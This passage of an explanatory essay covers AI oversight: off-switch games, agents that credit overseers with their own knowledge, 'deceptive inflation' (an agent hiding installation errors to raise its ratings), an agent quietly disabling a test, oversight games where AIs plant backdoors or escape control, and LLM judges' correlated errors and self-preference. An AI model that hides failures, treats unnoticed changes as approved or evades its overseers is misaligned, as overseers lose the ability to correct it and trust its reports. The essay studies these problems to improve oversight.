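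In this example, the AI has little reason to fight over the off switch because it expects the overseer, as its copy, to agree with its action. The greater risk is that it never asks her. If she does press the switch, an AI that was sure she would agree could also attribute her decision to a slip or a misunderstanding, and so ignore the evidence that the action was bad.

Asking a copy can still be worthwhile if its review adds something, such as further tests or more time spent on the problem. By the time the copy decides, its beliefs will then differ from the AI's.

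### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In one of their examples, an AI has code for deleting some of the human's files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code pays:

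| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human's best reply is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The best joint plan, which averages 1.75, is for the AI to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code. So even an AI with exactly the same goals as a rational human should sometimes act without asking.

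Garber and colleagues also proved that if the human knows nothing relevant that the AI doesn't, never asking the human is one of the best plans. This is the closest theorem to the copy case, but it applies when the human really has no extra relevant knowledge, and an AI that regards its overseer as a copy of itself only assumes this.

The same example shows what that assumption would cost. Garber and colleagues give the AI a correct picture of what the human knows, but the payoffs for two wrong pictures follow from their table:

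| What the AI assumes she knows | What the AI does | Average it expects | Average it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The version (correct) | Runs legacy code, asks about modern code | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Only the type of code, as the AI does | Never asks | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | Always asks | 2 | 1 |

In the second row, the AI gets the results it expected, so it can't tell from them that asking would have worked better. In the third row, it assumes the overseer knows everything it knows as well as what she knows herself. So it asks every time and treats each approval as her judgement of the code, though she has never seen it.

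How often an AI asks its overseer before acting is a poor guide to how well it understands her. Garber and colleagues found cases where, under the best plan, the AI asks less when the human has more information. In one example, there are three possible versions and two kinds of code. If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI should always ask before running the code. If she sees the whole number, the AI should run one kind without asking and ask only about the other, which also tells her which kind it has. The average payoff then rises from 1 to 1.33.

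### Silence read as approval

An AI that credits its overseer with its own knowledge will assume that she has seen and accepted things she never noticed. Suppose a coding agent disables a slow test and mentions this deep in a long log, and the reviewer approves the change without comment. Suppose also that half of all reviewers would mind, and that one who minds always objects if she notices. If q is the chance that she noticed, then after her silence the probability that she minds is

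(1 − q) / (2 − q)

An agent that assumes she saw everything sets q to 1 and becomes certain that she doesn't mind. If q is really 0.1, her approval only lowers the probability that she minds from 50% to 47%. After ten such approvals, each with an independent 10% chance that she noticed, the probability is still 26%.

Training can build in the same mistake without the agent holding any belief about its overseer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare examples of an AI's behaviour, and training rewards the kind they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the method assumes that people saw everything the AI did. In the paper's example, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. A user who sees no error can't tell a hidden failure from an untouched system.

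Suppose an untouched system is worth 0 and a failed installation −5. A user who thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent left the system alone will rate what she sees at −0.5. The training method assigns that rating to the failed installation, so hiding the error raises the agent's score by 4.5 without repairing anything. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy gains by making people overestimate its performance. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which a policy performs worse in order to make a good impression, for instance by cluttering the output with needlessly detailed logs. They proved that if what people see depends only on what happened, with no random noise, a policy that is best by this flawed measure but not in reality must have at least one of the two faults.

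Asking a human overseer doesn't guarantee that the human will check the action. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the AI chooses between "play" and "ask" at each step, while the human chooses between "trust" and "oversee". If the AI asks and the human trusts, the action runs unchecked. An AI that sees only that its action went ahead could wrongly conclude that the human had reviewed and approved it.

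The game also gives a projecting agent a reason not to ask. In a version set in a grid world with lava, entering the lava carries a penalty of 50 for both players, while asking and overseeing each carry a penalty of 0.1. Asking achieves nothing if the human is going to trust the agent, and overseeing achieves nothing if the agent is not going to ask, so "never ask, never oversee" is an equilibrium however much lava there is. An agent that feels safe and expects the human to feel the same has no reason to deviate from it.

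In Overman and Bayati's grid world, safety violations fell from about 15% to zero as the AI and its overseer learned together. The researchers then trained language models on office and household tasks with underspecified instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The AI asked for oversight at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer checked 99.8% and 2.7%, respectively. The "human" was the same 30-billion-parameter model as the AI, fine-tuned separately, so an AI can evidently learn to defer to something close to a copy. But deferring was worthwhile because the rules guaranteed a safe step whenever the AI asked and the overseer checked, whatever the overseer knew. The two models also trained together, and agents that coordinate well with a training partner often fail with people.

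### Learning what a misjudged overseer wants

An AI that defers still has to learn from the decisions it gets. Reward learning infers what people value from what they do, which requires a model of how their values lead to their choices. A common one treats people as noisily rational, so that they make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version, the human allows an action worth U with probability

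1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes.

Suppose a reviewer rejects a certain kind of change 73% of the time. An agent that thinks she is as consistent as itself might set β, the noise in her choices, to 1 and infer that such a change is worth −1 to her. If she is often distracted and her true β is 5, the change is worth −5. The agent has taken her mistaken approvals as evidence that she barely minds the change, so it will make the change for an expected benefit of 2, which is too small to make up for the harm. Language models seem prone to this kind of error, since they have predicted that people choose more rationally than people actually do.

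*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that an AI that treats an irrational person as noisily rational can make such poor inferences that it would do better to keep its initial guess. Even a rough correction that identified the right type of irrationality gave significantly better results.

How much damage does a small error do? Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that it can lead to an arbitrarily large mistake about what someone wants, but only by constructing a person whose quirks fall on exactly the actions in the data. Under milder conditions, they found a limit:

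expected squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between how the person acts and how the model predicts she acts. The constant c reflects how sharply behaviour distinguishes one set of values from another. Halving the error in the human model halves the limit. The conditions fail in some simple navigation problems, but they held for many of the natural biases that Hong and colleagues tested. The result is fairly encouraging for an agent with a slightly wrong picture of its overseer. It is less encouraging for an agent that projects itself onto her, because D may be large. Watching more of her decisions won't reduce D unless the agent also revises its picture of her.

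Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a way for AI systems to avoid crediting people with knowledge they lack. In a well-known case from 2017, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators approved because it looked like a grasp. Standard training then rewards the hand for being in front of the ball. If the system has a model of what the evaluators believed they saw, it can treat their approval as approval of grasping instead.

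In Lang and Forré's theory, a person's feedback is calculated by multiplying how strongly she believes each feature she cares about is present by how much she values it, then adding the results. With enough varied feedback and a correct account of her beliefs, the system can solve for the values. When her beliefs don't vary enough, several sets of values fit equally well. Nobody can list all the features a person uses, so Lang and Forré suggest building the model of her beliefs from a large pretrained network. They haven't tested this, and such a network might reintroduce the original problem. The role-playing models that repeated speech their characters couldn't hear would be unreliable for modeling what an evaluator believes.

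### Overseers who really are weaker

An AI can also fail to defer because it sees its overseer accurately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what to do and the toddler can't judge whether it is doing it, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. They proved that if the AI is certain what an action is worth, deferring is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that when the human's rationality is limited, an AI will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Milli and colleagues showed that an agent with a good model of an imperfect human's preferences can serve her better by acting on them than by following her literal instructions.

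These results matter more as AI systems become more capable than the people and programs that check them. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treated oversight as a contest between an AI that tries to evade control and a weaker one that tries to stop it. They had language models play both sides of four games, fitted an Elo rating for each role, and related it to the models' general ability, as measured by a public chatbot leaderboard. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger in general ability, allowing for a chain of overseers in which each model, once checked, oversees a stronger one.

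| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two AIs argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful change to a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a narrated simulation | 9.4% |

In the code game, more capable attackers won more often, while more capable overseers were hardly better at catching them. These attackers won more because they produced working backdoors more often, not because their backdoors were harder to see.

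The figures come from play between models in simple settings, so they are at best a rough guide to human oversight. But if an overseer's r does fall as the gap widens, it may drop below the AI's own confidence. An AI that modeled her accurately would then expect to do better alone. Projection would make that AI slightly more willing to ask her, because it would think of her as an equal.

The four games measure whether an overseer can detect an opponent's deception, whereas the Off-Switch Game depends on the human knowing what she wants. Someone who could never find a backdoor may still know that she doesn't want her old photographs deleted, however sensible the deletion looks to the AI. She keeps this advantage however capable the AI becomes, but an AI that attributes its own preferences to her will not recognize it.

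### Measuring an AI's picture of its overseer

Recent frontier models often remark that they may be under test, according to the system cards (safety reports) that developers publish with them. This suggests that the models treat evaluators as separate parties with their own purposes, though a model could do so and still assume that an evaluator shares its knowledge.

A direct experiment could measure how much an agent values deference. The agent would face a series of decisions with the payoffs in the worked example, and could ask a reviewer whose record shows that she is right 90% of the time. Each request would deduct points from the agent's score, and the deduction would rise until the agent stopped asking. The agent should accept a deduction no larger than the gain over acting alone, 10r − 6, which is 3 points when r is 0.9. An agent that regards her as a copy would accept no deduction.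 One that stops asking at 0.6 points is behaving as if r were 0.66, like the agent whose model of her was 80% copy.

A low price could also mean that the agent distrusts reviewers. To tell the difference, the experimenters would ask the agent to predict the reviewer's decision on each action before it chooses. A projecting agent would expect her verdicts to match its own, while a distrustful one would expect her to make mistakes. Telling the agent that the same record belongs to an automatic checker would show whether it discounts people in particular.

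A separate experiment should test how an agent interprets a reviewer's silence. Two agents could receive the same history of approvals without comment, except that the access log shows the reviewer opening the file with the disabled test in one history but not in the other. Her silence is much stronger evidence that she accepted the change if she opened the file. If both agents go on to disable further tests equally often, they are treating her silence as acceptance even when she never saw the change.

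The results would be hard to interpret if an agent asked for permission at any price. Developers can train a language model to ask for permission out of habit, and such a model might defer reliably without estimating what its overseer knows. The experimenters then couldn't use the price to infer how the model represents its overseer, so they would have to rely on its predictions.

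## What goes wrong when the overseer really is a copy?

An agent that models its overseer as a copy of itself is sometimes right. Language models have become the standard graders of other language models' output, as Pombal, Rei and Martins note in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Often the same model both produces the output and assesses it, as in self-refinement, where a model criticises and rewrites its own drafts.

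When the reviewer is a copy of the agent, self-projection predicts its verdict correctly. But the agent has usually corrected the faults it could see before it submits its work, and a copy is likely to miss the rest.

### How much a second look catches

Suppose a worker gets 10% of items wrong and a reviewer misjudges 10% of items. A mistake gets through when both err on the same item. If their errors are independent, this happens on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of items. If they share all their errors, it happens on 10%, and the review achieves nothing. In general, if each has an error rate of p and their errors have a correlation of φ, the share of items that both get wrong is

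p² + φ · p(1 − p)

| Correlation between their errors | Items both get wrong | Worker's mistakes the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The value 0.39 is the average correlation between two models' errors in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the majority's label as correct. The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. So even a reviewer from a different company may catch little more than half of the mistakes, though it would be expected to catch nine-tenths if the errors were independent.

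The table slightly overstates undetected errors for questions with several wrong answers, because a reviewer that makes a different mistake will notice that the two answers disagree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. With 60% agreement, the 4.5% in the table would fall to 2.7%. On another set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

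Comparing models' answers can't expose an error they share if it is consistent with the rest of their output. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) finds that such errors produce no contradictions, so checks that look for contradictions miss them.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of similarity, CAPA, that allows for this:

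κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement on a question is the product of the two models' probabilities for each option, summed over the options. These values are then averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach if they spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. For example, if each question has four options and both models give the correct one an average probability of 70%, chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.76 then gives κ = (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. Independent models score 0, and the maximum is 1.

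Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and it was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after allowing for shared developers and architectures.

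Nobody has established what causes this trend. Faulty answer keys could explain part of it, since two good models that correctly answer a question with a wrong key would appear to share a mistake. But that can't explain why judges also share errors on tasks where people supply the ratings. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automatic grader and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one such grader's confident errors. Using each vendor's more expensive models did not remove the correlation.

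### Marking by one's own answers

A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own idea of the answer. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 exam questions. The scores a judge gave correlated with its similarity to the model it was marking, at 0.84 on average. Some of this reflected real quality, but after they controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of the answers by its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

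Kim and colleagues isolated one way this can happen by using a model's own answers as the key for marking other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked them down wherever they were right and it was wrong. A judge that works this way treats its own answers as correct, so it can favour related models without any separate preference for them. It would be a poor overseer for a stronger system even if the two shared no mistakes.

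### Does a judge favour its own work?

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own outputs, or itself, above others of equal quality. Research on its causes starts with Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to compare summaries of news articles, without saying who had written them. All three tended to prefer their own summaries. GPT-4 also identified its own summary 73.5% of the time when it was shown beside one by a person or another model.

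To test whether recognising its own writing makes a model prefer it, researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After training on 500 examples, both were over 90% accurate, and the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship. These results suggest that recognition causes the preference but don't prove it. The preferences were also unstable. GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of comparisons when the order of the two summaries was swapped, and Llama 2 did so in 89%.

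A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) distinguished this from bias by using problems with checkable answers. They looked at comparisons in which exactly one of the two answers was right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because its own answer was seldom the wrong one.

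The 86% still doesn't prove bias. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may be unable to recognise the solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. Let s be the probability that the judge votes for a wrong answer over a given better one. They calculate

self-preference = s(judge's own wrong answer) − s(another model's wrong answer)

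for the same question and the same better answer. If a judge votes for its own wrong answer 50% of the time and for another model's 45% of the time, only 5 points count as self-preference.

Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference in reproductions of four earlier studies. On the news summaries, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured other models' inferior summaries over their own inferior ones by 18 to 23 points. On general-knowledge questions, however, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points.

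A wrong answer that passes review does the same damage to people relying on the review whether the judge was biased toward the author or couldn't see the fault. The remedy depends on the cause, because hiding the author's name can only help with bias.

### The effect of a name

Some experiments change the identity assigned to the judge while keeping the work the same. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) found that GPT-4o, when used through its public website, associated its own name with good words. It did not do so through the developer interface, where it could not identify which model it was. Telling it that it was ChatGPT restored the preference, and telling it that it was Gemini reversed it.

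They then asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate job candidates who had praised one model or another, security software built on one of them, and medical chatbots. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated a chatbot's safety at 4.77 out of 7 if it ran on GPT and 4.61 if it ran on Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it gave the GPT chatbot 4.57 and the Gemini chatbot 5.12.

Across all these experiments, the option linked to the model's assigned identity would come out ahead an estimated 65.6% of the time. The estimate is calculated from separate ratings of the options, not actual choices between them, and pools true and false identities. Most of the differences in ratings were under a quarter of a point. When half the experiments were repeated with an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, the figure was 64.9%.

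*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested labels on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rated their own and one another's selections on a seven-point scale. The selections contained no writing by the models, so style couldn't reveal which model had made them. Without labels, GPT-5.5 rated its own selections 0.86 points higher than others', while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. Chae and colleagues found no overall self-preference after they adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring points of the scale.

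They then labelled each selection as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. Scores were 0.43 points higher with the first label than with the second, and it made no difference whether the label was true. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own, whereas GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's. In another test, on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered feasibility scores. Believing that work is its own therefore biases a judge even when the belief is false, though not always in the work's favour.

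### When the facts are checkable

One might expect precise criteria to prevent all this. Pombal and colleagues gave 12 models programming solutions and asked whether each would pass particular tests. They knew the true results from running the code. For each judge, they calculated

(share of its own failed tests that it marks as passed) / (same share for unrelated models)

A judge without self-preference has a ratio of 1. GPT-5's ratio was 20, although it was the most accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its ratio for code by a related OpenAI model was 12. Most other judges had ratios between 1 and 2.

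The general difficulty of spotting GPT-5's bugs doesn't fully explain its self-preference. When Pombal and colleagues compared only solutions that were about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio was still 14 or 15 among the hardest and 7 among easier ones, although in the easiest group it passed none of its own failed solutions. A blind spot could still cause much of the self-preference. If GPT-5 wrote a bug because it misunderstood the problem, it may misunderstand it again when it reviews the code.

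One could separate these causes by telling GPT-5 that its own code came from another model. If it then caught more of the bugs, its belief about who wrote the code would be part of the cause. If it still missed them but caught equally subtle bugs in other models' code, the more likely cause would be a blind spot it shares with the author, though it might also have recognised its own style.

### What other judges can add

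Pombal and colleagues replaced each single judge with a majority vote of five models from different families. The table shows how the ratio for each member's code changed:

| Author of the code | Ratio when it judges alone | Ratio under the five-family vote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
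| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The vote removed most of GPT-5's advantage. GPT-5's own vote can't account for the rest by itself, because at least two other models had to make the same error.

Mixed panels do less for accuracy. In Kohli's experiment, the nine judges' majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% if their errors had been independent. On two similar datasets, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A standard formula converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

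k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391). Kohli also tried weighting the judges by accuracy and other established ways of combining votes, but these closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

Choosing a single reviewer from another company may not help much either, because most of the overlap in wrong answers is common to models in general. In Kim and colleagues' larger set of models, the base rate of agreement on wrong answers was 40%. Sharing a developer raised it by about 7 points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. In the smaller set, the base rate was 60%, and sharing a developer added only 2 points.

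### Hidden authorship and longer reasoning

Removing names is easy, and Chae and colleagues' results suggest that it prevents bias from labels, but a judge may still recognise a text by its style. In Pombal and colleagues' programming test, the open-weight judges had a ratio of 1.88 for work they recognised as their own and 0.72 for work they didn't. Other researchers have tried to disguise authorship by swapping synonyms and paraphrasing. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to that experiment, two of the three models had no self-preference for the disguise to remove.

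The evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they first reasoned at length. With Roytburg and colleagues' control, the benefit was inconsistent, and reasoning increased self-preference in Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found no reduction in self-preference when they gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 more reasoning effort on an instruction-following test.

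For code, developers can often run the tests instead of asking any model whether they would pass. The result doesn't depend on any misunderstanding the author and reviewer share, unless one of them also wrote the tests.

### Where to put the human checks

People also make correlated mistakes, but apparently fewer. By Kohli's measure, the human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. This comparison favours people somewhat, because a human majority defined the right answer.

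A small random sample can reveal a shared blind spot. If 4.5% of items contain a mistake that both the worker and the reviewer missed, a person who checks 100 random items has a 99% chance of finding at least one, provided she recognises it. But if there are 10,000 items, she will correct only about 1% of the mistakes. So sampling is mainly useful for measuring how far to trust the reviewer, and Kim and colleagues recommend doing this separately for every pairing of judge and model. AI judges can't replace much of this human checking. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half.

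If people check only the items on which AI judges disagree, they will miss any errors the judges all share. In Kohli's main dataset, the nine judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and these included 251 of the panel's 280 errors. Reading all 681 would catch most of the errors, but it would mean checking about two-thirds of the work. It would also miss the other 29 errors, which were among the 319 pairs on which all nine judges agreed. Someone who also read a random tenth of the agreed pairs could expect to find about three of the 29. That would be enough to show that unanimous verdicts are sometimes wrong, but about 26 errors would still get through.
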